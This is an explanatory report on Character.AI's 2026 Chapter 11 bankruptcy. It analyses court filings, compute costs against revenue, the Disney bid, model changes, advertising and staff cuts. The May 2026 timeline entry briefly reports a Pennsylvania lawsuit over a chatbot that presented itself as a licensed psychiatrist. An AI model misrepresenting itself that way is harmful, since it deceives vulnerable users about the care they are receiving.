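# Why Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026

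## What was Character.AI, and what happened in October 2026?

Character.AI is a companion chatbot service where people hold continuing conversations with AI characters for company, role-play or entertainment. Its maker, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, about five years after two Google researchers founded it and three and a half years after investors valued it at $1 billion. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating, protected from its creditors, while it reorganises or finds a buyer. The service was still online in early December 2026, and a buyer was awaiting the court's approval.

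### The service and its founders

Users of Character.AI exchange messages with characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. The replies often include written gestures and facial expressions, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), which reprints a CNN story. Anyone can make a character by writing a few words of description, with the option of adding sample phrases and personality traits. Users had made more than 18 million characters by October 2023, according to a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. People used the characters to write stories, to practise a language or a job interview, and to vent.

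The basic service was free. From May 2023, subscribers paid $9.99 a month for faster replies and to skip the waiting room, where free users waited a minute or two at busy times. Running a trained model to produce a reply, which the industry calls inference, takes processing power, so free users who chatted for hours cost the company money. The service had 30 million monthly users in October 2023, and the 3.5 million who visited on a given day spent about two hours there on average. In August 2024, 54% of users were between 18 and 24, according to Contrary Research. The minimum age was 13, or 16 in the European Union.

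Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. De Freitas had led the Google team behind Meena, an early conversational model. The two worked together on its successor, LaMDA, and left Google because it was reluctant to release the technology to the public. Their first chatbots were practical, such as travel planners and coding instructors. By 2026 the company described itself to the court as an "entertainment platform".

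In March 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led a $150 million funding round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion. The company could spend only the $150 million, since the valuation was the price of the whole company implied by what the investors paid for their share. They agreed to that price two months before the company had a subscription to sell.

Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google in August 2024, with about 30 of their staff, under a deal that also licensed the company's technology to Google. The company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, stepped in as chief executive. Karandeep Anand took over in 2025 to repair the company's reputation on safety after lawsuits by the families of teenage users had badly damaged it. Anand left for Disney in September 2026. Colin Adams, who also works for an advisory firm, Areté Partners, was chief executive by the time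 of the filing.

### The bankruptcy, step by step

Character Technologies filed a voluntary Chapter 11 petition in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware (case 26-11603). On this form, a company lists its largest unsecured creditors, the ones with no collateral behind their claims, and estimates its assets and liabilities by ticking a range for each. Character Technologies ticked $50 million to $100 million for both assets and liabilities. The "more than $50 million in debt" in Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* is the bottom of that range, not a calculated total.

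Google headed the list of creditors, with a claim of just over $4 million. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the list also included Pennsylvania and Kentucky, as litigants. Any money the states might win in court was a contingent liability, a debt that may or may not fall due, and in October nobody could say how large it would be.

The company still had about $59.4 million in cash, according to another court paper cited in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). That was many times what it owed Google and enough to cover very roughly seven months of operating losses at the August 2026 rate. US law does not require a company to be insolvent before it files for bankruptcy, and a company that wants to sell itself has good reason to file while it can still pay for its servers.

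The petition triggers the automatic stay, which halts private lawsuits against the company and stops creditors from filing new ones, collecting debts or seizing property while the case runs. Governments can generally keep enforcing their regulatory laws, but they cannot collect money judgments. On October 13 the company asked the court to restate the stay in an order addressed to parties worldwide, and to confirm that nobody could end a contract with it merely because it had filed for bankruptcy. It also asked for permission to pay up to $2.5 million in old bills from the suppliers that host its data and keep the service online. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) describes these requests, which lawyers call first-day motions. They are mostly routine, but without them a company under court protection could not pay an old bill from its cloud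 provider.

A first-day declaration accompanied the motions. This sworn statement describes the business, how it reached bankruptcy and why the judge should grant the company's requests. Adams signed it on October 13.

Character Technologies used Chapter 11 to look for a buyer rather than to shed debts and carry on. In its announcement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the process could end with a bid that would keep the platform running or, failing that, a wind-down.

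Such a sale takes place under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Ordinarily, someone who buys a whole company usually takes on its debts and lawsuits too. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) compares this to buying a house and finding the last owner's unpaid bills. In a section 363 sale, the buyer chooses particular assets, the court approves the terms, and the assets normally pass to the buyer free of earlier claims. People with claims on the old company, such as a family suing over a child's death, can then be paid only from the money left in it. Park cites a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could buy its assets free of such claims.

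It may not be obvious what a bankrupt AI company has to sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists what the company owns in its AI systems, and in the content they generate, among the threshold questions in such cases. This was a concrete problem for Character.AI because users had made the characters, and many were based on originals that belonged to someone else. In September 2025, Disney sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported.

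A year later Disney made the stalking horse bid, an opening offer agreed before the auction that sets the minimum price others have to beat. It offered $20 million for what CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes as a non-exclusive, perpetual license to the company's intellectual property. It did not offer to take over the chatbots. The court's rules allowed separate bids on the company's other assets, and anyone who wanted to keep the service running would have to make one. The court approved the rules on November 4, and bids were due at noon on November 24, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

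### The reasons the company gave

In an October 13 court application, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said it could not bring in enough cash to support the business in its present form because of its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The announcement to users put legal and regulatory problems first, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and referred to costs only as "operational".

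These reasons need testing separately because each would have hurt the company in a different way. High costs produce an operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue, even if nobody sues. Lawsuits take money directly through lawyers' fees and settlements. They can also do harm before any payment is made, if investors and buyers stay away because the eventual liability is unknown. Regulators may have hurt the company through changes to its product. From October 2025, Character.AI closed open-ended chat, meaning free conversation between a user and a character, to people under 18, and it may have lost income as those users left. The company's sentence leaves out two other possible explanations. One is that the 2024 deal with Google took away the people who might have rescued the business, and the other is that investors were pulling back from AI startups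 in general.

Two compatible explanations for the bankruptcy emerged within a day of the filing. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) concluded from the court papers that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, which would explain why the company needed new money. The company's investment banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that potential buyers had liked the product and its audience but found the "litigation and regulatory overhang" too great, which would explain why nobody supplied that money.

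### How far to trust the main witness

Most of the evidence on the company's finances comes from the Adams declaration (docket no. 18). The figures quoted from it and from the petition come from press reports. The fullest account of the declaration is *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), from PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising.

Unusually for a chief executive, Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, which the company has proposed to the court as its financial adviser. His predecessor had left for Disney only weeks before, so his account of 2024 and 2025 presumably relies more on company records and what colleagues told him than on his own memory. He wrote the declaration to support a set of requests to the judge, including one about the rules for a quick auction.

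To serve that purpose, the declaration has to convince the judge that the company cannot go on as it is, which is a reason to describe the finances as bleak and to blame things outside management's control. It also has to convince buyers that the company has something worth having. Bot Mutiny quotes one sentence from the declaration that serves both aims: "Character's impressive technology is expensive to operate".

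Adams's monthly revenue and spending figures are probably the most reliable part of his account, because he gave them under oath and creditors, bidders and the United States Trustee (the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies) all had reason to check them. His statements about causes deserve less weight, because financial records can't show why an investor turned the company down.

The user numbers are even less reliable. The declaration gives about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the service, but elsewhere it mentions "tens of millions of users". A motion filed the same day gives 163 million past and present users. Rijo points out that the declaration's two user counts are consistent only if "tens of millions" means registered or lifetime accounts, which the declaration does not specify. It also does not specify whether the company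 measured the 12 million and the 120 minutes before or after it barred teenagers from open-ended chat, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of that decision.

### Timeline

- **November 2021:** Shazeer and De Freitas found Character Technologies.
- **March 2023:** Andreessen Horowitz leads the $150 million round at a $1 billion valuation.
- **August 2024:** The founders return to Google under the licensing deal.
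- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sues over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.
- **August 2025:** The company hires an investment bank to look for buyers or new money, as Rijo reports from Dunayer's declaration.
- **September 2025:** Disney sends its letter. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, orders seven chatbot companies, Character Technologies among them, to detail their child safety measures.
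- **October 2025:** The company begins to close open-ended chat to under-18s.
- **January 2026:** It agrees to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent.
- **May 2026:** Pennsylvania sues over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.
- **September 2026:** Disney and the company sign a services agreement, and Anand moves to Disney.
- **October 12, 2026:** The company files its Chapter 11 petition.
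- **October 13, 2026:** Adams signs the first-day declaration. Disney's stalking horse agreement bears the same date.
- **November 4, 2026:** The court approves the bidding rules.
- **December 1, 2026:** Date set for the auction.
- **December 3–4, 2026:** Dates set for the hearing on the sale.
- **December 17, 2026:** Deadline for Disney's deal to close.

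## How much did the service earn, and what did it cost to run?

In August 2026, two months before the filing, Character.AI took in about $5.3 million, its highest monthly revenue to date, and cost between $13.3 million and $14.3 million to run. Its largest cost was compute, the processing power it used to train and run its models, but it would probably have lost money that month even if compute had been free.

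### The accounts

Rijo took the revenue figures and the operating loss from the Adams declaration. Koebler reported the compute and salary figures from the same document, and Bot Mutiny repeated them. The monthly averages for 2026 and the total costs in the last row are calculated from those figures.

| Item | Period | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | January 2024 | $0.6 million |
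| Subscription revenue | August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising revenue | July 2025 | $0.5 million |
| Advertising revenue | August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| All revenue | August 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Compute | 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Compute | 2025 | $10 million |
| Compute | January–August 2026 | $7.0 million ($56.1 million in total) |
| Salaries and benefits | January–August 2026 | $2.5 million ($19.7 million in total) |
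| Operating loss | August 2026 | $8–9 million |
| Total costs (revenue plus loss) | August 2026 | $13.3–14.3 million |

The revenue figures are for single months and the compute figures are averages, so comparisons between them are approximate. August's compute bill was probably a little below the $7.0 million average, because the company had been cutting compute costs since 2024.

*Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), from the payments trade site PYMNTS, reports the $56.1 million spent on compute over eight months alongside monthly revenue that "exceeded" $5.3 million. That figure was the peak, but "exceeded" makes it sound like a minimum. Even if the company had earned $5.3 million in all eight months, its revenue would have been $42.4 million, $13.7 million less than it spent on compute.

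The company also began offering in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of the $5.3 million, so either Adams counted these purchases under subscriptions or they brought in too little to show.

Some of the money that reached the company's bank accounts was not revenue. Its main operating account at Silicon Valley Bank received app-store and advertising income and insurers' repayments for some legal settlements. Rijo found this in the company's request to keep using its existing accounts.

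### Who paid

About 139,000 people subscribed in December 2024, according to an earlier PPC Land report that Rijo cites. At $9.99 each, they would have paid about $1.4 million a month. *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the whole company's revenue by July 2025 at a rate of about $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. Subtracting the $0.5 million from advertising leaves about $2 million a month from subscriptions.

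If that estimate is right, monthly revenue grew by $2.8 million over the next 13 months. About $2 million of that came from advertising and $0.8 million from subscriptions.

August's $2.8 million in subscription revenue is equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers paying the list price, or roughly 2.3% of the 12 million monthly active users (people who used the service at least once in a month). Discounts would raise that share and in-app purchases would lower it, but the great majority of users paid nothing.

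### What one user earned and cost

August's revenue was about $0.44 for each of the service's 12 million users, and the average compute bill was about $0.58 per user. The service therefore lost 14 cents per user before salaries. Its total costs were between $1.11 and $1.19 per user, so it needed to earn at least two and a half times as much per user to break even.

The user count is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the comparison between revenue and compute costs. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million monthly users for February 2025. If the service still had that many in August 2026, it would have earned about $0.27 per user and spent about $0.35 per user on compute, so revenue would still have covered only about three-quarters of the compute bill.

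The older count also allows a rough comparison with the year before. In mid-2025, with 20 million users, the company earned about $0.13 and spent about $0.50 on compute per user each month. If both user counts are right, revenue per user more than tripled in about a year. Compute cost per user rose slightly, even though the total bill fell, because the number of users fell faster.

These averages combine subscribers, who paid $9.99 each, with free users. If only free users saw the advertisements, each brought in about $0.21 in August. Subscribers probably chatted more than free users, but even if each used ten times the average amount of compute, or nearly $6 worth, their fees would have covered it. The remaining compute would have cost about $0.46 per free user, more than twice what the advertisements earned. On any reasonable assumption about subscribers, the shortfall on compute came from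 free chat.

### What an hour of chat cost

If all 12 million users spent the reported average of 120 minutes on the service every day, they would use it for a total of 720 million hours in a 30-day month. At $7.0 million for the month, compute would cost just under one cent per hour of use, while revenue would be about 0.74 cents per hour.

This overstates the total hours, because many monthly users surely don't visit every day. In October 2023, only 3.5 million of the service's 30 million monthly users visited on a given day. If the same proportion held in 2026, about 1.4 million people chatted for two hours on a typical day, or 84 million hours a month. Compute would then have cost about 8.3 cents an hour, and revenue would have been 6.3 cents. An hour of chat therefore cost between one and eight cents in compute, depending on how many people came back each day.

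The company and its infrastructure partners put the number of queries, or requests to the model, at more than 1 billion a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. At 30 billion queries a month, the average compute bill comes to about 0.023 cents per query, and the company gave most replies away for free.

The query count is also a weak check on the hours. One billion queries a day among 12 million people is about 83 each, or one every minute and a half over two hours. Among 1.4 million people it is about 700 each, or one every ten seconds, which is very fast for someone reading a reply and typing an answer. The number of daily users may therefore have been well above 1.4 million, which would put the hourly cost nearer the low end of the range. But the query count and the user count may come from different months, and a single message may set off more than one query.

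### Why heavy use was expensive

A companion chatbot costs more to run the longer people talk to it. For each message, the model processes the recent conversation, then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with another round of calculation for each token. Engineers can store the results for earlier parts of the conversation to avoid repeating that work, but the stored results take up memory on expensive chips. By contrast, a video site pays for a programme once and can then send out each additional copy for very little.

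Character.AI charged subscribers a flat fee, which was still $9.99 a month in May 2026, according to a complaint by the Pennsylvania Department of State. Subscribers also had shorter waits, which made it easier to chat for longer. Each extra hour they chatted added to the company's costs but not to its subscription revenue.

The heaviest subscribers may have lost the company money, depending on the hourly cost of compute. At 8.3 cents an hour, a subscriber who chatted for four hours a day would use up the whole $9.99 monthly fee. No subscriber could use it up at one cent an hour, because that would take about 1,000 hours and a month has fewer than 750.

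Longer visits can bring in more advertising revenue because they leave room for more advertisements. But in August, advertising earned about 36 cents for every dollar the company spent on compute. Unless subscribers accounted for most of the compute, an average hour of free chat cost more than it earned from advertisements.

An extra hour of chat can cost less than the average hour. A company that has already rented a block of chips can serve more chats at quiet times for almost nothing. When demand at the busiest hours exceeds what those chips can handle, the company must either pay for more chips or make people wait, as Character.AI did with its free users.

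Character Technologies would have had difficulty charging more because larger companies could offer something similar for less. Sacra points out that Google, Meta and OpenAI can afford to lose money on character chat if it keeps people using their other products. Character Technologies had no other product whose revenue could cover its inference bills.

### Would free compute have saved the company?

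Character.AI would have lost $1–2 million in August even without compute costs. It earned $5.3 million that month and spent $13.3–14.3 million. Subtracting the average compute cost of $7.0 million leaves $6.3–7.3 million in other costs.

This result depends on using an average for August. Free compute would have eliminated the loss only if August's compute bill had been at least $8 million, the size of the loss. That is unlikely, because the bill averaged $7.0 million a month over the first eight months of the year and had been falling since 2024.

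The company spent about $1.7 million more on compute alone than it earned, before counting staff, lawyers or marketing.

Salaries and benefits came to about $2.5 million a month, or about $29,000 for each of the 86 full-time employees Rijo reports at the end of September. The true average was probably lower, because people had been leaving and the company would have had more staff earlier in the year.

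Compute and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month, $4.2 million more than the company earned in August. This supports Koebler's reading of the court papers, because Character Technologies would have had these costs even without the lawsuits, and its highest monthly revenue covered little more than half of them.

### Where the rest of the money went

Rijo puts compute at 45% of the company's costs. If that share is for August, compute cost between $6.0 million and $6.4 million that month. This is somewhat below the eight-month average, as expected when the bill is falling.

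The 45% could also refer to January through August as a whole. In that case, $56.1 million of compute implies total costs of about $125 million, or $15.6 million a month. Monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so the average monthly loss would have been at least $10.3 million. That is plausible too, since Bot Mutiny reports that the company described its August loss of $8–9 million as an improvement.

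Either way, the 45% is consistent with the other figures. Dividing the $7.0 million average by August's total costs gives a higher share, 49% to 53%, but that compares an eight-month average with a single month.

Depending on which of these readings is right, the company was spending $4–6 million a month on top of compute and salaries, which was more than its whole payroll.

The company's costs included legal bills and marketing. Insurers repaid part of the settlements, so the company itself paid less than the headline amounts. Adams attributed the growth in subscriptions partly to increased marketing, so the company had to spend money to win at least some of that $2.8 million a month.

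App-store fees were probably a smaller item. Apple and Google have traditionally kept up to 30% of what users pay through their stores. If every subscriber had paid that way, the stores would have kept about $0.8 million in August, but the real amount must have been lower because many subscribers paid through Stripe, a payment processor. According to Rijo, the bank account that received the Stripe payments held about $5.4 million on the day of the filing, equal to nearly two months of all subscription revenue. If Adams reported revenue after the stores had taken their share, the fees are not part of the $4–6 million.

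The company also paid outside suppliers for data storage and safety services, and Rijo reports that it considered these suppliers irreplaceable. It asked to pay them up to $2.5 million in overdue bills, but that limit is a poor guide to their monthly charges. Some of the cloud bills may already be included in the compute figure.

The company spent money on safety staff as well as suppliers. Disney had hired most of the workforce by the time of the filing, and Rijo reports that six of the 18 remaining employees worked on keeping the platform safe. Even with free compute, the company would have had to pay people to deal with what users and characters wrote to each other.

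Cloud contracts could have made the bills harder to cut. Customers who rent chips often commit to a minimum spend in return for a lower price, and they owe that minimum even if they use less. If Character Technologies had made such a commitment, losing users would have reduced its revenue sooner than its costs.

Some of the remainder may not have been cash. An operating loss usually includes items such as the falling value of equipment and shares given to employees, which a company can report as costs without paying out any money.

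It is harder to judge whether the business could have recovered because the totals do not show how the remainder was divided. Legal bills would have shrunk once the lawsuits ended, but payment fees and safety work would have grown with the number of users.

### Failing with revenue at its peak

By August 2026 the company was much closer to covering its compute costs than it had ever been. In January 2024 it earned $0.6 million from subscriptions. Compute cost $13.8 million a month that year, or $23 for every dollar that subscribers paid. The company was spending about $4 on compute for each dollar of revenue by July 2025, and about $1.30 by August 2026.

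Revenue had also passed the company's target, though perhaps late. In the summer of 2025, Character.AI expected revenue to reach a rate of $50 million a year by that December, according to PYMNTS. In August 2026 the rate was about $64 million.

But by then it had lost a great deal of money. Between January 2024 and August 2026 it spent about $342 million on compute alone. Even if subscriptions had brought in their monthly peak of $2.8 million for all 32 months, and advertising its monthly peak of $2.5 million from July 2025 onward, revenue would have been about $125 million. The true total was well below that, since subscription revenue was at times under $1 million a month. Bot Mutiny quotes Adams as writing that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", which is consistent with these figures.

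Revenue was also growing too slowly to close the gap before the cash ran out. From July 2025 to August 2026, monthly revenue rose by a little over $0.2 million each month. If that pace had continued and costs had stayed at August's level, the company would have lost another $150–190 million before breaking even after three to three and a half years. This estimate is generous, because more users would have needed more compute.

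The company had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed. That probably included some or all of the $7.5 million that Disney had paid in advance, according to Rijo. Disney's payment equaled about a month of losses. At that pace, the company would have needed roughly another $90–130 million to reach break-even. Its bankers had searched for a year without finding a buyer or new money, so it could survive only by cutting costs much faster than it had so far.

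## Why did cheaper models, advertising and staff cuts not close the gap?

Character.AI cut its costs and raised its revenue substantially, but its initial loss was too large for these changes to close the gap. Monthly revenue rose by about $2.8 million between July 2025 and August 2026. The compute bill fell from an average of $10 million a month in 2025 to a little over $6 million in August 2026, assuming compute made up 45% of costs that month, the share Rijo reports. If other costs stayed the same, the company was losing about $15 million a month in mid-2025 and cut that loss by a little over two-fifths in about a year.

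Character.AI's compute bill halved between 2024 and 2026, but the gap did not close. Koebler concluded that making the product worse to save money "did not work". The company also started late. It spent $13.8 million a month on compute throughout 2024 and did not put advertisements in the app until mid-2025.

### Giving up its own models

Character.AI originally trained its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a company adapts to a particular use. In August 2024, as its founders left for Google, the company announced a change, saying that many more pre-trained models had become available and that it saw an advantage in using other developers' models alongside its own (quoted in Willison, 2024).

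Pre-training teaches a model language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text, and it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model replies, for example by teaching it to stay in character. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so Character.AI could skip pre-training and pay only for post-training.

The switch took more than a year. In July 2025 the company released a tool for adapting large open models (Zhang, 2025, *Character.AI Unveils pipeling-sft*). It had built the tool to experiment with DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. By December the company had moved its focus to building on open-source models (Kim, 2025, *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining*). It was still running some of its own models in January 2026.

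Bot Mutiny quotes Adams as crediting part of the fall in spending to "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models". But a company can stop pre-training only once, and stopping doesn't reduce the cost of each reply, because an open-weight model needs as many chips to answer a message as a proprietary model of the same design. The published compute totals combine training and inference, so some of the fall since 2024 probably reflects the end of pre-training, and inference probably fell by less than the totals suggest.

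The switch also made the company easier to copy, since any competitor could start from the same models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage based on a fixed level of capability.

### Getting more replies from each server

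The company also moved inference to cheaper chips. Piyush Srivastava and Karnik Modi of the cloud provider DigitalOcean explained how in *Technical Deep Dive* (January 2026). They worked with Character.AI and the chip maker AMD on one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Qwen3-235B contains 128 groups of parameters called experts. It uses only a few of them for each token, which reduces computation, but the server must keep them all in memory. The engineers tuned it for requests with 5,600 tokens of input (instructions and earlier conversation) and 140 tokens of output, a ratio of 40 to 1.

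They wanted each server, which held eight AMD chips, to answer as many requests per second as possible without making users wait too long. They first split one copy of the model across all eight chips, so each chip held about 29 gigabytes of it and the chips had to exchange results constantly.

They then put two copies on the server, each on four chips. Each chip now held about 58 gigabytes of the model, which left most of its 256 gigabytes free. Each copy was slower than the single copy, because each chip had about twice as much calculation to do. But the chips spent less time exchanging results, and the two copies together answered about 45% more requests per second than the single copy had. The new rate was 91% higher than Character.AI had managed with other cloud providers.

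Two other changes helped the server handle long conversations. The engineers stored the results of earlier calculations as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly halved the memory those results took up. They also reused the results when a user sent another message, and Character.AI sent each user's messages to the same machine, where the results were stored.

If a server answers 91% more requests for the same rent, each request costs 48% less, close to the 50% cut in serving costs that AMD advertises. However, DigitalOcean and AMD ran the test themselves, and it covered only one model and one typical request length. They also compared their tuned system with a "generic, non-optimized" one, so Character.AI might have gained some of the same savings by tuning its old servers.

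Character.AI's average compute bill fell by 30% from 2025 to 2026. It would have fallen further if every part of it had become 48% cheaper, but the company also used other models. Savings from the move may also have started before the end of 2025, which would have lowered that year's average.

According to DigitalOcean, the work led to a multi-year contract worth eight figures a year, or at least $10 million. A commitment that large may have made the bill harder to cut as users left.

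### Advertising, limits and a cheaper subscription

Before it put advertisements in chats, Character.AI sold space in its social feed to companies such as Yelp and Webtoon, according to Sacra. July 2025 was its first full month of in-app advertising. Users first noticed advertisements in the middle of chats in October 2025, and the company confirmed a wider rollout in February 2026, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026). Advertisements reached the browser version on April 15, according to Reddit posts collected in RoboRhythms' *Character AI Just Added Ads to Its Website Version* (2026).

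In March 2026 the company amended its contract with a large advertising provider. Adams, quoted by Rijo, called it a "programmatic revenue-share and incentive arrangement". In programmatic advertising, software sells each ad space automatically, usually by auction. Under a revenue share, the provider and the app split the proceeds, and the incentive presumably paid Character.AI extra for meeting certain targets.

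Most of the growth in revenue seems to have followed these changes. *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports total revenue of $2.8 million in December 2025. If that figure is right, revenue rose by only $0.3 million in the five months after July, then by $2.5 million in the next eight, and the company missed its target for the end of 2025 by about a third. However, the December figure could be a mix-up, because it is identical to subscription revenue in August 2026.

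To cover the whole loss in August 2026, advertising would have had to bring in $10.5–11.5 million that month instead of $2.5 million.

Character.AI also tried to reduce free use. In March 2026 it announced limits on features including "swipes", which let users have the model write another version of a reply. Limiting swipes saves compute and gives heavy users a reason to subscribe. The company could also charge these users through in-app purchases, introduced earlier in the year, but the published accounts do not report this revenue separately.

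The main subscription stayed at $9.99 a month. On September 28, two weeks before the filing, the company launched a cheaper plan, described in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026). The plan cost $4.99 a month or $2.49 a week and offered fewer advertisements and a daily allowance of messages on the better models. A year of weekly payments would have cost more than a year of the main subscription.

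The cheaper plan came too late to affect the August accounts. Closing the gap would have taken 1.6–1.8 million new subscribers at $4.99 each, or 13–15% of the company's monthly users, even if they cost nothing to serve. Existing subscribers could also switch to the cheaper plan, and each switch would cancel out the income from one new subscriber. Free users kept unlimited messaging, which was the company's most expensive promise.

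### Pipsqueak 2 and the users' complaints

On April 28, 2026, Character.AI announced Pipsqueak 2 as the new default model for free users, promising better memory and more consistent characters. PiunikaWeb reported that the company retired some older models immediately and planned to remove others around May 8.

Landymore describes the replacements as cheaper models. Having fewer models could also have saved money, because each one takes up server memory even when few people use it.

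Users complained that Pipsqueak 2 repeated itself, paraphrased what they had written and added melodramatic descriptions. One called it "lobotomized", according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* (May 2026), whose reporter had never seen a user base "so uniformly upset". Company employees started a feedback thread that drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative, and some users set up separate forums to protest or look for alternatives.

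Users were also angry about the advertisements, usage limits, content filters and age checks. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, said in April that the restrictions and advertisements "have been frustrating" but were necessary to keep the service free, according to RoboRhythms' *Character AI Wants the Roleplayers Gone in 2026*.

PiunikaWeb found that a revised Pipsqueak 2 got a somewhat better reception in mid-May. Many users still preferred the older models, and the company annoyed them further by bringing one back only for subscribers. That month the app averaged 2.2 stars across 2.16 million reviews on Google Play's *Character AI* page.

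The Reddit posts and reviews don't show how many people left, since the posts come from users who care enough to write them, and someone can leave a one-star review and keep chatting. The user counts suggest a large decline, from 20 million a month in February 2025 to about 12 million in Adams's declaration. But the company closed open-ended chat to teenagers during the same period, so the counts don't show how much of the decline was due to Pipsqueak 2 or advertising.

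Subscription revenue peaked in August, three months after the worst of the backlash. Either few subscribers left or the company's marketing attracted enough new ones to replace those who did.

Losing free users could have reduced the company's losses. By the earlier estimate, each free user cost about 46 cents a month in compute and brought in about 21 cents from advertising. If a million had left, the company would have saved about $250,000 a month, provided it could stop renting the chips they had used. It would also have lost people who might have subscribed later.

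### Job cuts

Character Technologies also cut jobs, and other employees resigned. Many left because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny. The resignations saved salaries, but the company could not choose who left, and it still needed engineers to reduce its compute costs.

Salaries and benefits averaged $2.5 million a month in 2026. Even dismissing every employee in August would have closed less than a third of the gap. By the end of September, the company had about one full-time employee for every 140,000 monthly users.

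### Why the bill fell more slowly than the price of AI

Character.AI's average compute bill fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year between 2024 and 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the company's bill would have dropped from $13.8 million a month to about $125,000.

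How fast the cost of running a model falls depends heavily on the test used to measure performance. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites much slower declines of about 3-fold and 25-fold a year on two mathematics tests. None of these tests measures how well a model plays a character.

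Epoch AI's estimate applies to a fixed level of performance. Newer models can often match an older model's score at a lower cost, but a company benefits only if it switches to them and its users accept the change. Character.AI's users objected strongly to losing their old models.

A company can also spend the savings from cheaper models on improving its product. Character.AI said that PipSqueak 3, which replaced PipSqueak 2 as the default for new chats in September 2026, kept better track of conversations. If a model does this by taking in more of the earlier conversation, each message requires more computation.

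Suppose a company can get equally good replies from a new model at a quarter of the price. It moves half its traffic to that model and doubles the text the model processes for each message. That half of the traffic now costs half as much as before, so the total bill falls by only a quarter.

The company also rented whole servers, and the rent does not necessarily fall as quickly as the cost of generating a test answer. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More efficient software could lower the bill only if the company gave up some servers, and it had to keep enough for the busiest hours.

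### How long would break-even have taken?

If revenue and the compute bill had both kept improving at their recent rates, Character Technologies would have broken even about one and a half to two years after August 2026. The earlier estimate of three to three and a half years was based on costs staying at their August level.

The compute bill had been falling by about 3.5% a month, based on the averages for 2025 and for January–August 2026, whose midpoints are ten months apart. Revenue had grown by about $0.2 million a month since July 2025, or $0.3 million a month since December if Landymore's figure is right.

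The table starts with the August loss of $8–9 million and a compute bill of $6.2 million, the middle of the range implied by the 45% share. It holds all other costs constant.

| Monthly growth in revenue | Compute bill | Time to break even | Total losses until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | Stays the same | 37–42 months | $150–190 million |
| $0.3 million | Stays the same | 26–29 months | $100–130 million |
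| $0.2 million | Falls 3.5% a month | 22–25 months | $80–105 million |
| $0.3 million | Falls 3.5% a month | 17–19 months | $65–85 million |

About two months of these losses would have come before the October filing. After that, if the compute bill had kept falling, the company would have needed another $50–90 million to reach break-even. It had about $59.4 million in cash, as Rijo reports. That would have been just enough at the low end of the range and about $30 million short at the high end. If costs had stayed at August's level and revenue had grown by $0.2 million a month, the company would have been about $75–115 million short. The earlier figure of $90–130 million was higher because it also included the losses from before the filing.

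These cases are probably too optimistic, because they require revenue to roughly double while the compute bill falls by about half. Much of the recent improvement came from changes the company could make only once, such as introducing ads or moving to cheaper servers. The company was also losing the engineers who might have found further savings.

Falling legal bills could have helped the company break even sooner, but a large settlement could have used up its cash. With lawsuits still pending, the company could not safely plan to spend all its cash on reaching break-even, so it needed outside money even in the best case.

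## What did the 2024 Google deal leave behind, and why did new money not come?

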